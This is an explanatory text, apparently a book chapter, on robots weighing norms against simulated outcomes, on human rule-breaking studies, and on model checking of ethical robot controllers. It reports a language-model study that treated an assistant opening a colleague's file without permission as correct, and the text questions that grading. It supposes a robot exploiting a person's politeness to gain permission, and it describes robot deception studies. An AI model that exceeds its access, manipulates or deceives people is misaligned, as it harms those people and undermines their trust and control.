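Suppose that at each step Walter can do nothing, ask Oscar for permission to help, or help without asking. Suppose also that one of two outside events can happen at each step, such as the other team turning up or staying away. Each step then has 3 × 2 = 6 possible continuations, so ten steps have 6^10 = 60,466,176 possible futures. If a norm forbids helping without asking, each step has only 2 × 2 = 4 continuations and ten steps have 4^10 = 1,048,576 futures, which makes the search about 58 times smaller.

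Most of this saving comes from applying the norm at every simulated step. If Walter applied it only to its next action and then simulated every possible action after that, about 40 million futures (4 × 6^9) would remain. Walter therefore has to apply the norm inside the simulation, where the norm's conditions may change. For example, once the simulated Oscar has given permission, Walter no longer needs to ask.

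Simulating even a million futures takes too long for a robot that must act quickly. The e-puck's simulator could run about 60 simulations per second, so the full search would take nearly 12 days and the filtered one nearly five hours. In half a second, the robot could look only one step ahead with six continuations per step, or two steps ahead with four.

The danger is that the forbidden action may be the one that prevents harm. In the toxic spill example, Walter's norm against doing Oscar's work without permission leaves it only two actions to simulate, doing nothing and asking. Asking has a slightly better simulated outcome, so Walter asks while the chemical runs into the drain. Because Walter never simulated stopping the puddle immediately, its records would include only the two bad options and its choice of the better one.

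Walter could reconsider the forbidden actions whenever every permitted one leads to serious harm. But in the ten-step example, it would then have to search another 59 million futures during an emergency. A safeguard that needs less computation would be to simulate each forbidden action for one or two steps, which is enough to see a puddle reach a drain. Designers could reserve the absolute filter for actions they never want the robot to consider, such as driving over someone. Some planners avoid a strict filter by weighing norms during the search.

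### Norms as a judge

If Walter simulates first and applies norms afterwards, it will find that stopping the puddle immediately keeps the chemical out of the river. It can then choose that action by applying a norm against letting people come to harm. Bremner, Dennis and colleagues have built robots that work in this order.

Walter's norms don't reduce the amount it has to simulate here. It has to simulate all 60 million futures, or cut the search short in some other way, and then check the results against its norms. It must also record how each outcome came about, because a norm of asking before helping concerns what Walter does along the way, and a clear field looks the same whether Walter asked or not.

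One action can also lead to several outcomes, depending on when the other team arrives. If a norm against annoying the team rules out any risk of annoyance, Walter must help. If it allows a small risk and this team is usually half an hour late, Walter can let Oscar finish. The norm therefore needs a limit on the probability of a bad outcome, but Wilson and colleagues don't give one.

### Norms by default

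A robot can avoid most of the computation that simulation requires by simulating only when its norms aren't enough. On an ordinary afternoon, Walter would apply the permission norm and ask Oscar about the ball without simulating. It would simulate only if its norms conflicted, as the permission and subordinate norms can, or if it noticed something unusual, such as a puddle running towards a drain.

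If a simulation takes ten seconds and Walter needs one for every 50 decisions, it averages 0.2 seconds of simulation per decision. But it still has to wait the full ten seconds each time it simulates, and unusual cases are often urgent.

Knowing when to start simulating is also hard for the robot. Conflicts are fairly easy to detect, because two norms match and require different actions, but an unusual case may produce no conflict. SONAR's robot, for example, had no reason to think anything was wrong when it took a hat on a table as a sign of a captain. Similarly, the permission norm might match perfectly during the spill, so Walter would simulate only if it recognised the puddle as a reason to doubt the norm.

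People face the same problem, and psychologists have studied when they set a rule aside.

### How people decide when to break a rule

According to dual-process theories, people make moral judgments partly by applying quick rules and partly by deliberating. In the psychologist Fiery Cushman's 2013 version, one system assigns value to actions themselves and another to their expected outcomes. Someone considering the footbridge case might therefore feel that pushing is wrong while also calculating that it would save lives.

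Awad, Levine and colleagues propose in *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (2022) that deliberation also helps people find exceptions to rules. People may make an exception because they expect a better outcome, as when they push someone out of the path of a train, or because they expect the person the rule protects to agree. For example, taking coffee grounds from a colleague's desk may be fine if the colleague is likely to need the same favour later.

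In *When to Make Exceptions* (2022), Awad and colleagues recruited 407 people and kept the data of the 301 who passed attention checks. Each participant read about people who wanted to jump a queue at a deli, a bathroom or an airport security check, from a set of 25 scenarios. Participants said whether jumping the queue was acceptable, how long it would delay the others, how much it would benefit the person, and what would happen if people were always allowed to do it. The scenarios also varied whether the person had already waited for what they wanted. For example, someone who has queued for an apple and been given a rotten one has a better claim to go to the front than someone who has just walked in.

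The question "What would happen if everyone did it?" comes from earlier research. In *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020) call this way of thinking universalisation and test it with a story about 20 holidaymakers who fish in a lake. A new hook lets each person catch many more fish. If one or two people use it, nothing bad happens, but if more than seven do, the fish will die out. John wants to use the hook. He knows nobody else is going to, and there is no rule against it.

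Among 608 participants, 76% thought John's plan was acceptable when nobody else was interested in the hook, compared with 44% when everyone else wanted to use it but held back for the sake of the fish. The effect on the lake would be the same in both cases, so the difference seems to come from participants imagining what would happen if everyone felt free to use the hook.

Participants might instead have taken the others' restraint as a sign of an unwritten norm. To test this, the researchers told another 250 people that all the others would be interested in the hook but were personally committed to traditional fishing. When widespread use would destroy the fish, 51% accepted John's plan, compared with 93% when it would do no damage. The others behaved the same way in both versions, so a norm inferred from their behaviour can't explain the gap.

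Levine and colleagues express universalisation as a formula for the probability that someone will find an action acceptable:

P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + e^(τ(U(0) − U(n)) + β))

U(0) is how well things go if nobody acts, and U(n) is how well they go if all n interested people act. The number τ sets how strongly the difference between U(n) and U(0) affects the judgment, and β is a general leaning towards approval or disapproval. With τ = 1 and β = 0, an action has a 50% chance of approval if universalising it would make no difference, and a 12% chance if universalising it would lower the total by 2.

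Not everyone reasons this way. When the researchers varied the number of people interested in the hook, 55% of participants accepted John's plan every time and 18% never did. The remaining 27% changed their answers as that number changed, mostly around the point where the fish would start to suffer.

In the lake story, participants could read what would happen if too many people used the hook. In *When it is not out of line to get out of line*, Kwon, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) had participants work out the consequences themselves. They watched a video game, played on 39 maps, in which eight characters queued for water and one of them left the queue to go straight to it. One group of 49 people judged whether leaving the queue was morally acceptable, and another 50 judged how things would go if everyone felt free to do it. The researchers also simulated everyone taking the shortest path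 to the water.

On one map, the only well lay at the end of a narrow path. Leaving the queue there improved the group's total time and harmed the others only slightly, but participants still judged it wrong. If everyone had rushed for the well, they would have blocked the path.

Across all the maps, the predictions of a statistical model that combined universalisation with four measures of the actual outcome had a correlation of 0.891 with people's average judgments. Without universalisation, the correlation was 0.839, so universalisation helped, but the actual outcomes already predicted a lot. The separate weights are hard to interpret, because greater inequality counts in favour of leaving the queue. The measures probably overlap too much to show what each one contributes.

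None of the 49 participants thought it was always wrong to leave the queue. But *How universal is universalization?* points out that the evidence on universalisation and rule-breaking comes only from English speakers in the United States.

### Choosing a method by its cost

In *Resource Rational Contractualism*, Levine, Chater, Tenenbaum and Cushman combine rules, outcomes and agreement in one theory. They argue that a moral judgment would ideally match what rational people would agree to if they could negotiate. Nobody has time to negotiate everything, so people use shortcuts. They may follow a rule, or they may imagine the negotiation, which takes more effort but fits the case better.

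If this theory is right, people should put in more effort when the stakes are high. The evidence is mixed. In *Resource‐Rational Virtual Bargaining for Moral Judgment*, Trujillo and colleagues found that about a third of participants consistently used the rule and another third consistently used imagined bargaining, so only about a third might have switched between them. A model in which people put in more effort when the stakes were lower did not fit the data. *The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism* (2026) also argues that computational capacity alone doesn't determine which moral process people use.

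Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, apply the theory to AI. They propose that a system should choose the method m that maximises

E[Δu₁ × Δu₂ × … × Δu_N − C(m)]

Here E is the expected value, each Δu is one affected person's gain from the resulting decision, and C(m) is the cost of using the method. Multiplying the gains favours decisions that benefit everyone. Gains of 3 and 3 give 9, while gains of 5 and 1 give 5.

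Suppose that following a norm would give Oscar and the waiting players' coach a gain of 2 each and take almost no computation. Multiplying their gains gives a score of 2 × 2 = 4. Suppose also that a simulation would take enough computation to subtract 3 from the score. If it would find a plan that gives them 3 each, the score is 3 × 3 − 3 = 6, and Walter should simulate. If the best plan it could find would give them 2 and 2.5, the score is 2 × 2.5 − 3 = 2, and Walter should follow the norm. But Walter has to guess what a simulation would find before running it.

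Levine and colleagues tested a rough substitute for this guess on four language models. They told each model to apply a simple rule if the case was standard or the stakes were low, and to imagine a negotiation if the case was unusual and the stakes were at least moderate. They used 120 easy cases, in which both methods lead to the same answer, and 120 hard ones, in which everyone would benefit from breaking a rule. In one hard case, an AI assistant can win a million-dollar grant for a research group by opening a file that belongs to a colleague who can't be reached. The assistant doesn't have permission to open the file, but it could do so because of a mistake in the folder's settings.

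Models that always used rules produced little text but did badly on the hard cases. Those that always simulated a negotiation were almost perfect but produced the most text. Models that chose between the two methods were in between on both accuracy and amount of text.

However, the researchers decided which answers were correct, and in every hard case they chose breaking the rule. Some people would disagree and say, for example, that an assistant should never open a private file just because a lock is broken. The instructions for imagining a negotiation also told the model to maximise mutual benefit, which was the researchers' own standard for a correct answer. The high scores therefore show that the models could follow the method, but not that the method gives good answers.

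The instructions also told the models to assume that their answer wouldn't necessarily set a precedent. Walter can't assume this, because Oscar's trust depends on how consistently Walter behaves.

For a robot designer, this research mostly shows what human partners might tolerate. Every participant in the queue study allowed some exceptions, so a robot that never made any might seem unreasonable to them. But they were judging characters in a game, and people may give a robot less leeway than they give each other. The studies also don't show that a robot should copy how people think. A robot may simulate a puddle better than a person can but be much worse at noticing that a situation is unusual.

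### Simulation as a source of norms

A robot can also simulate before it faces a decision and store the result as a norm. Levine and colleagues describe universalisation as a way of generating new rules. The participants who objected to John's hook, for example, were in effect proposing a rule that nobody at the lake had made.

Walter could do something similar overnight. It could simulate a month of work under each of three norms, never helping, always asking, and helping whenever it is idle, and adopt the one with the best results. Picking up one orange ball does Oscar little harm, but if Walter did so whenever it was idle, Oscar might end up with hardly any work of his own, which would not show up in a simulation of one afternoon. If always asking gave the best results, Walter would ask on the field the next day without simulating anything.

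The main advantage is that the robot needs to run the simulation only once. Twelve days of computing is too long on a football field, but it is possible before Walter starts the job, and other robots could use the same norm.

Simulation can also help revise a norm when circumstances change. Levine and colleagues give the example of a sign that reads "emergency vehicles only", which may have no purpose once the emergency is over. They suggest that an AI system could simulate what the people affected would agree to now, or ask them, and then write a better rule. If Oscar had said yes to Walter's last 40 requests, Walter could simulate helping without asking and then propose that Oscar give it standing permission.

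It would be safer for Walter to propose the change to Oscar than to make it alone. If Walter's simulation of Oscar is wrong, using it once leads to one bad decision, but turning it into a norm repeats the mistake every day. Asking Oscar to approve the new norm gives him a chance to catch the error and lets him know about the change before Walter starts behaving differently.

### Norms in the model of other people

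Norms can also help a robot predict what others will do. Wilson and colleagues mention this use when they define a norm, but they don't build it into their simulation.

Suppose that in Walter's simulation, Oscar can respond to a request with yes, no or silence. Ten requests then have 3^10 = 59,049 possible sequences of responses. If Walter assumes that Oscar follows a norm of answering his colleagues, it can rule out silence, which leaves 2^10 = 1,024 sequences.

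The queue study comes close to this arrangement. Kwon and colleagues simulated characters who kept to the queue and characters who ignored it. People who keep to a queue are much easier to predict. To simulate everyone ignoring it, the program had to plan a new path for each character at every step, treating the others as obstacles, and the researchers averaged five runs for each map. *How do People Universalize?* notes that a full simulation would be even harder, because each person would plan while anticipating what the others would do, knowing that the others were doing the same.

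In the ball-clearing job, Walter would know from a norm about bookings that the players expect an empty field at the booked time. Walter could then predict that they will be annoyed if it isn't ready, without knowing anything about them individually.

The prediction will be wrong if people don't follow the norm. A better model would give each norm a probability of being followed. If Oscar answers nine requests out of ten, Walter should still simulate Oscar not answering, but give that outcome a weight of 10%. This saves less computation than ruling the outcome out, though Walter could still ignore the least likely sequences.

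Walter can know other people's norms without following any itself. If it predicted that Oscar was too polite to refuse, it could use this to get permission for things that he would rather do himself. Walter therefore needs another of the arrangements to govern its own behaviour.

### When the parts disagree

Sometimes the robot's norms will favour one action and its predictions another. The simplest solution is to always give one priority over the other. If norms take priority, Oscar knows what to expect, but Walter will stop to ask during the spill. If predictions take priority, one wrong guess about Oscar's mood is enough for Walter to ignore a norm. The priority can also vary between norms. Walter might never break a norm against injuring people, whatever it predicted, but might act without asking first if it predicted that this would prevent serious harm.

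A threshold is more flexible. Walter would follow a norm unless it predicted that breaking the norm would prevent much more harm than it caused. For example, stopping to ask might create a 30% chance that the chemical reaches the drain, a harm of 100, while helping without asking would annoy Oscar, a harm of 5. Breaking the norm would then reduce the expected harm by 0.3 × 100 − 5 = 25. With a threshold of 20, Walter would act at once. On the football field, where asking takes only a few seconds, it would ask.

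The threshold keeps Walter from breaking the norm because of small prediction errors, but it can also make Walter too cautious. If Walter put the chance of the chemical reaching the drain at 20%, breaking the norm would reduce the expected harm by only 15, so Walter would stop to ask. It makes sense to set the threshold low for reliable predictions, such as where a puddle on a slope will flow, and high for unreliable ones, such as how Oscar will feel.

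When there is time, Walter can also let Oscar decide, although Oscar doesn't speak for the players who are waiting for the field.

The robot could also have another reasoner to choose between conflicting recommendations. Arkin, Borenstein and Wagner (2019) set out a plan for one in *Competing Ethical Frameworks Mediated by Moral Emotions in HRI*. Their robot would get recommendations from three ethical frameworks: utilitarianism, which seeks the greatest overall good; Kant's theory, which imposes universal duties; and W. D. Ross's theory, in which a more important duty can override a lesser one. An arbiter would then choose an action based on the situation, similar past cases and the moral emotions involved.

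The researchers chose two situations in which a robot might have a reason to deceive someone. In one, it plays a game with a child and could lose on purpose. In the other, it helps an older person learn to sort pills and could deceive them to reduce their frustration, possibly at some risk to their safety. The researchers planned to ask 100 to 200 people what the robot should do in such situations, and to ask ethics experts what each framework would recommend. The answers would become the arbiter's stored cases.

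The robot would also calculate how much empathy a situation calls for:

empathy = a × (β − θ)

Here β is how strongly the situation evokes empathy, θ is the robot's threshold for responding, and a is how necessary an empathic response is, from 0 to 1. With β = 0.8, θ = 0.3 and a = 0.5, the result is 0.25. This number would influence the arbiter's choice, but the plan doesn't specify which emotions should favour which framework.

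Arkin and colleagues present no results, so the paper can't show whether an arbiter chooses better than a fixed priority or a threshold. The arbiter relies on similar past cases, so it might also have trouble with the unusual cases that make the norms unreliable. For Walter, a stored case about helping a proud colleague could be useful on the football field but misleading during a spill.

The project also counts the robot as successful if it chooses as ordinary people typically would or as ethics experts would agree it should. If most parents would let a child win a game but most experts would object to the deception, the researchers would have to decide which group the robot should follow.

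## How does a robot simulate outcomes and then judge them by explicit rules?

Alan Winfield's robotics group in Bristol and the computer scientists Louise Dennis and Michael Fisher in Liverpool spent several years on a robot that simulates first and then applies norms to the results. Winfield's group already had the consequence engine, and Dennis and Fisher had tools for proving that a decision-making program keeps to a specification. They hoped to show that a robot would choose as its rules required in every possible case, including untested ones.

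The e-puck that rescued other robots from a virtual hole was hard to check in this way. Its priorities were weights in a sum, and the program that calculated the sum also steered the robot. The researchers could run it 33 times and count the rescues, but they couldn't determine from those runs what it would do on the next one.

### From a weighted score to a ranking

In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield replaced the weighted sum with declarative rules, which state what makes one action better than another and leave the program to find the best one. The new engine works in two steps:

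1. It models the applicable actions. For each action the robot can take now, it runs the simulator and records what happens to each party, such as "human, collision".
2. It evaluates the outcomes. It gives each one a severity: 0 for safe, 4 for a collision and 10 for a fall into the hole. It keeps the actions that are least bad for the party with the highest priority, here the humans. From those, it keeps the ones that are least bad for the next party, the robot.

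Let S(p, a) be the total severity of action a for party p. Each filter then takes a set of actions A and keeps

{a ∈ A : S(p, a) ≤ S(p, a′) for every a′ ∈ A}

If several actions survive both filters, the robot takes the one that brings it closest to its goal.

Suppose that a woman is walking towards the hole and the robot has five possible moves.

| Move | Severity for the human | Severity for the robot | Squares from the goal afterwards |
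|---|---|---|---|
| Drive to the goal | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Stand still | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Block her from the near side | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Block her from the far side | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Block her and then roll into the hole | 4 | 4 + 10 = 14 | 2 |

The first filter keeps the three blocking moves because they have the lowest severity for the human, 4. The second discards the move that ends with the robot in the hole. Of the two moves left, the robot chooses to block her from the far side because that leaves it closer to its goal. The simple if-then rule in the original e-puck design would have kept all three blocking moves, since it ignored the robot's safety once a human was in danger.

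With a weighted sum, the robot could let the woman fall if its goal was valuable enough. If reaching the goal earned 20 points and the robot subtracted the severities, driving to the goal would score 10 and blocking her would score −8. The filter prevents this by considering the goal last. Dennis and colleagues point out that suitable weights can produce the same ranking, and that the e-puck's weights did. But the ranking is easier to see in the rules, because a reader would have to work it out from the weights.

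The filter still does some arithmetic, adding up the severities for everyone in the same party so that the robot harms as few people as possible. If the simulator reports each person separately, bumping into three people scores 12 and letting one fall into the hole scores 10, so the robot would let the one person fall.

### Model checking

A model checker is a program that explores every possible run of another program, or of a model of it, to see whether a given property always holds. It runs the program until information arrives from outside, picks one possible value and continues. When the run ends or reaches a state it has already examined, the checker goes back to the last point where it picked a value and tries another. If the property fails, the checker reports that run as a counterexample.

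A decision that depends on three yes-or-no facts has only eight cases, so a person could test them all. Each further fact doubles the number, so a person soon has to test only a sample and could easily miss an important case. The checker tests every case, provided there are few enough to get through.

Engineers write the properties in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. The two used here are □ ("always") and ◇ ("eventually").

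Dennis and Fisher's checker, Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), can also check statements about what an agent believes. It works on programs that run in Java, so the researchers had to rewrite the consequence engine. Their results apply to the rewritten engine, not to the program that drove the e-puck.

### Two humans and a hole on a grid

The e-puck's arena has infinitely many positions, so Dennis and colleagues replaced it with a five-by-five grid. The hole was in the middle, and the robot and two humans, H1 and H2, started in a column along one side. At each step the robot could move to any square, and each human had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

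The checker proved that the robot always reached its goal, but it could not prove that the humans always stayed out of the hole, because they sometimes fell in. The robot moved in straight lines, and in several situations the hole lay between it and the human who was about to fall.

The researchers therefore tried a weaker property. They had the grid tell the robot when a human was in danger and when the robot had a safe path to that human. With B for "the robot believes that", they proved

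□(B(H1 is in danger) ∧ B(there is a safe path to H1) → □¬B(H1 is in the hole))

If the robot ever believes that H1 is in danger and that it can reach H1 safely, it will never believe that H1 has fallen in. The same property was proved for H2.

It is surprising that both properties held. If both humans moved towards the hole at once and the robot had a safe path to each, it could rescue only one, and one of the properties would fail. This never happened because the robot always drove to the far corner, the safe square closest to its goal, before it could tell that anyone was in danger. From there, whenever both humans were in danger, the hole was between the robot and H2. An if-then statement is true whenever its condition is false, so the property for H2 held partly because the robot had moved to where it had no safe path to H2.

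The researchers then exported the model to PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities. H1 never fell into the hole, and H2 fell in with a probability of 0.71875. At least one human always stayed safe, and both did about 28% of the time. The e-puck had done worse on both measures. Dennis and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the crude grid, where the robot could cross the whole arena in one step and the humans moved at random.

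So the probabilities provide little information about the real robot, but they reveal a weakness in the design. The preference for squares near the goal was only meant to break ties between equally ethical moves, but it determined which human fell. The engine simulated one action at a time, so it couldn't predict that a harmless first move would leave it with no good second move.

The researchers also checked the engine without the grid, using four abstract actions. Each action could have any combination of four outcomes: the human in the hole, the robot in the hole, the human in a collision and the robot in a collision. This makes 16 yes-or-no facts, or 65,536 combinations. In all of them, the engine selected an action that put the human in the hole only if every other action did too. It selected an action that put the robot in the hole only if every other action either did the same or harmed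 the human.

These results don't depend on any particular surroundings. But an action could cause at most one human collision and one human fall, so the check could not reveal the problem with bumping into three people.

### A robot that plans its own rescues

Bremner and colleagues, who include Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, built the next version on a NAO humanoid robot. They wanted its ethical reasoning to be proactive (able to start an action when doing nothing would lead to harm), transparent and verifiable. The ethical layer sits between the part of the controller that chooses tasks and the part that moves the motors. It works as follows:

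1. The controller suggests some tasks, each of which is a place to walk to.
2. A simulation module predicts the outcome of each task.
3. A decision module checks whether any task keeps the human far enough from danger. If none does, it calls a planner.
4. The planner suggests new tasks that might protect the human, and the simulation module predicts their outcomes too.
5. The decision module picks the best task from both lists, and the robot starts walking.
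6. A recorder logs what each module did.

The simulation works much as it did in the group's earlier NAO robot, but it guesses the human's goal from her direction of travel instead of her gaze, and it assumes she doesn't know which objects are dangerous. For each task, the module measures how far the human and the robot each end up from danger, how far the robot is from its objective, how long it will wait at the meeting point before the human arrives, and how far it must walk. The earlier robot combined its measures into one score, but this one passes them on separately.

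A governor that only blocks bad actions can stop a robot from pushing someone into a hole, but it cannot generate the option of standing in their way. The planner generates such options by finding the earliest point on the human's predicted path that the robot can reach in time, then adding two evenly spaced points further along. The e-puck's controller had to propose every square of its grid as an option, whereas the NAO's controller proposes only the places it might go anyway, and the planner adds others when they are needed.

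But the designers wrote this method for only one kind of danger. If a shelf were about to fall on someone standing still, the robot would have no path to block. Bremner and colleagues concede that the method doesn't generalise well, and suggest that a later planner could use machine learning to search for options.

### How the robot compares its options

The decision module is a belief-desire-intention agent. It uses Asimov's laws as sample rules, with two lower-priority rules added, and compares any two tasks in this order:

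1. Prefer the task that keeps the human further from danger (first law).
2. If they tie, prefer the one that brings the robot closer to the objective a human has ordered (second law).
3. If they still tie, prefer the one that keeps the robot further from danger (third law).
4. If they still tie and the human is far from danger, prefer the task with the longer wait at the meeting point (rule 4a). If she is close to danger, prefer the shorter walk (rule 4b).

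Rule 4a allows for errors in the predicted walking times, and rule 4b reflects the risk that a walking NAO will fall over.

Two tasks tie on a measure if both meet its threshold. With a threshold of 1.5 metres, for example, a task that leaves the human 1.6 metres from danger ties with one that leaves her 2.5 metres away, so the robot can choose between them based on its orders. If the tasks leave her 1 metre and 1.2 metres away, neither meets the threshold, and the robot prefers the second.

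Walter, the ball-scooping robot, could use the same kind of threshold so that a trivial delay for the players doesn't outweigh Oscar's pride. The designer would still have to choose a number, such as two minutes, but Oscar and the players could argue about that choice more easily than about a weight on solidarity.

### Five experiments

The researchers used two NAO robots, one with the ethical layer and one as a proxy human, in an arena with a dangerous object A and a safe object B. The ethical robot walked at about 4 centimetres per second and the proxy at 2. The first four experiments repeated those done with the earlier NAO robot and did not use the extra rules. The ethical robot again kept itself safe, walked into danger when ordered to, and, even when it had an order to follow, stopped the proxy from reaching danger. The fifth experiment repeated the rescue with the extra rules.

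In the first rescue, the human walked towards A while the robot's task was to go to B. The robot's logs show that it compared five places: A, B and three points on the human's path. Going to A, B or the last point on the path would have left the human too close to danger. The other two points would have put the robot at risk, so it chose the one further from A. It misjudged the walking times and arrived from the side instead of in front of the human, but the rescue still worked because the robot updated its plan about once a second.

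In the fifth experiment, the researchers also lowered the danger thresholds from 1.5 metres to 1 metre. Two of the meeting points now counted as safe for both robots, so the robot could use rule 4a to choose between them. It chose the later one, where it would have longer to wait, which left more room for errors in timing. This time it met the human on the path as intended, but the human came much closer to A.

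Each result comes from a single demonstration, which Bremner and colleagues describe as representative of several trials. The experiments show that the robot can do these things but give no success rate.

### The ethical black box

The robot has an ethical black box, similar to an aircraft's flight recorder. It stores timestamped records of the robots' positions, the tasks considered, the measures for each task, the agent's beliefs, the rule the agent applied and the results of the comparisons. After the first rescue, an investigator could use these records to see that the robot rejected B because going there would have left the human too close to danger.

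The earlier NAO robot rescued its human even though the published formula gave too small a difference in scores for it to step in. A log of the scores would show where the program departed from the formula.

*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) explains why the ethical black box should record the internal states of the robot's ethical reasoning. Records from the moments before an accident would let an investigator find out exactly why the robot made a wrong decision. Researchers still had to work out which data to record, how often, over what period and how to protect people's privacy. In *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (2022), Winfield, van Maris and colleagues proposed a draft open standard for a device or software module that securely records sensor data, motor commands and control decisions.

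Investigators would also need to practise using such records. For *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (2024), Winfield, Webb and colleagues had volunteers act out an accident involving a wearable robot. Other volunteers interviewed the wearer and the witnesses and compared their accounts with the black box data to establish what happened, why, and how to prevent it from happening again.

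Limited storage could make it hard to investigate harm that builds up slowly. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) describes a recorder that keeps only the most recent data. Flight recorders typically hold 17 to 25 hours, and car recorders as little as 30 seconds. That is enough to investigate a collision, but if Oscar asked for a different partner after months of feeling slighted by Walter, the recorder would contain only Walter's last day or so at work.

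### What the model checker proved

The experiments covered five situations. To cover the rest, Bremner and colleagues automatically translated the decision module into a form that AJPF could check. They checked the version of the module that the robot uses when a human has given it an order.

The checker supplied the module with every possible combination of the results it uses, without simulating any walking. When two tasks are compared by how far they leave the human from danger, the first can be better, the second can be better, or neither. The same three results are possible for the robot's objective and its own safety. For walking distance and waiting time, one task is always better. The human can also be close to danger or not, so two tasks give 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 216 combinations. Three tasks give three pairs to compare and about 2.5 million combinations.

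The researchers checked four properties:

- First law: if the robot chooses task 1, then either task 1 doesn't put the human in significant danger or task 2 puts her in greater danger.
- Second law: if it chooses task 1 although task 2 would bring it closer to its ordered objective, then task 2 puts the human in more danger.
- Third law: if it chooses task 1 although task 2 is safer for the robot, then task 2 either leaves the robot much further from its objective or puts the human much closer to danger.
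- Decisiveness: the robot eventually chooses some task.

| Property | Time for two tasks | Time for three tasks |
|---|---|---|
| First law | 43 seconds | 64 hours |
| Second law | 48 seconds | 73 hours |
| Third law | 52 seconds | 76 hours |
| Decisiveness | Not reported | About 3 days |

All the properties held, but the three-task results needed extra assumptions. Without them, the researchers gave up on verifying the three laws after a week, and decisiveness quickly failed. It failed because the checker had supplied impossible answers, such as that task 1 is better than task 2, task 2 better than task 3, and task 3 better than task 1. No task in such a circle is best, so the module chose none. The researchers then excluded circles, which also reduced the number of cases.

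In their supplement, Bremner and colleagues prove by hand that the robot's comparisons cannot form a cycle. This result depends on how the robot defines a tie. A single fixed threshold prevents cycles, but treating distances within 10 centimetres of each other as equal could create one. Suppose tasks 1, 2 and 3 left the human 1, 1.08 and 1.16 metres from danger, and task 1 were the safest for the robot and task 3 the most dangerous. Task 1 would beat task 2 and task 2 would beat task 3 on the robot's safety, but task 3 would beat task 1 on the human's.

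The proof also assumes that no two tasks have exactly the same score on any measure. If two tasks tied on everything and beat all the others, the module would choose neither. Such a tie is unlikely with measured distances, but it could leave a human without help. The researchers planned to remove the assumption.

The robot also sometimes compares more than three tasks. Bremner and colleagues consider three sufficient because the planner adds three, but in the first rescue the robot chose between five. Five tasks form ten pairs and about 4 × 10²⁰ combinations, far too many to check one by one. The proof by hand covers part of this gap, because if there are no circles or ties in the comparisons, one task is always best, however many there are.

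### What such a proof covers

The proof covers what the robot chooses, given its beliefs. Bremner and colleagues say they can show that a robot acts for the right reasons, but that nobody can show it will always do the right thing in an unpredictable world.

Suppose someone leaves a pan of boiling oil on object B, which the robot has recorded as safe. The human walks towards B, and the robot doesn't stop her. She burns herself, but the robot has broken none of the four properties, because it didn't believe she was in danger. The same is true if the simulator predicts she will stop and she doesn't, or if the planner misses the only point from which the robot could have stopped her. In each case, the robot still makes the best choice from its list, according to its beliefs.

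The proof also assumes that the robot compares tasks correctly. The checker tried every possible answer to "which task leaves the human further from danger?", but it never ran the code that works out the answer. The formal definition printed in the paper reverses this comparison, so taken literally it prefers the task that leaves the human closer to danger. If the robot's code had contained the same mistake, the robot would have let the human walk to A and the proof would still have succeeded. The evidence that the code was right comes from the experiments, so the two kinds of test complement each other here.

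The robot could also check some assumptions while it works. Bremner and colleagues describe a monitor that detects events that violate the proof's assumptions, which signals that the proof no longer applies. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, report on monitors for a robot arm that grasps space debris. The monitors detected faults that the engineers had deliberately introduced, and tests on a physical arm revealed problems with requirements that had seemed satisfactory in simulation. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues still list modelling an unpredictable environment among the main difficulties in verifying autonomous systems, and consider how to assure such systems an unresolved problem.

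### Later verified robots

One response is to prove something simpler. *Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) adds a safety agent to a four-wheeled robot that inspects nuclear sites. The agent's only rule is to stop immediately if an obstacle is within 5 centimetres. The team verified the agent with AJPF, used a second tool to verify its connection to the rest of the robot, and tested the whole system in simulation and in a laboratory.

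This agent doesn't simulate anything, so a bad prediction can't cause a wrong decision. But its decisions still depend on its sensors, which the proof doesn't cover. The proof also covers only the command to stop. A robot moving at half a metre per second travels 5 centimetres in a tenth of a second, so it could obey the rule and still hit the obstacle.

Other researchers have worked on the rules themselves, which the Liverpool proofs take as given. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) presents a tool that helps lawyers, ethicists and other non-programmers write social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms in a language close to English, and find faults in them before any robot uses them. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (2026) describes how to check a robot's design against such norms. In its example, the designers have accidentally made a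 robot finish its current task before responding to an emergency. The checker produces a counterexample in which the robot responds late to a person lying on the floor because it is fetching ingredients for a meal.

### Fuzzy rules for risk

A proof about yes-or-no rules is awkward when the facts are matters of degree. Dyoub and Lisi (2025), in *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation*, use fuzzy logic to estimate the risk of harm and choose an action to match. Their example is a care robot whose patient refuses her medicine. The robot rates the severity of her illness and her mental condition from 0 to 10, and converts the ratings into degrees of words such as "high" and "bad". It then finds the risk of physical harm from these rules:

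| Mental condition | Low severity | Medium severity | High severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Low risk | Low risk | Medium risk |
| Average | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
| Bad | Low risk | High risk | High risk |

The robot accepts the refusal if the risk is low, tries again later if it is medium, and tries again at once if it is high. The rules contain the experts' predictions, so the robot doesn't simulate what will happen to this particular patient. Her right to refuse is also not an input.

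To check the rules, Dyoub and Lisi turn them into a fuzzy Petri net, a diagram in which markers move from conditions to conclusions. They follow every route the markers can take to look for rules that are missing, contradictory, circular or redundant. They found no such errors, but this check of the rules' structure can miss important omissions. When they compared the rules with a reference model meant to record what experts in the field require, they found that the rules ignored the long-term consequences of missing the medicine.

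Two cases from the reference were tested after the missing rule was added. Each rule has a certainty factor, and the strength of a conclusion is the strength of the rule's weakest condition multiplied by that factor. In the first case, "high severity" is true to degree 0.9 and "bad mental condition" to degree 0.8. The rule's certainty factor is 0.9, so "high risk" has a strength of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, which is above the required 0.7.

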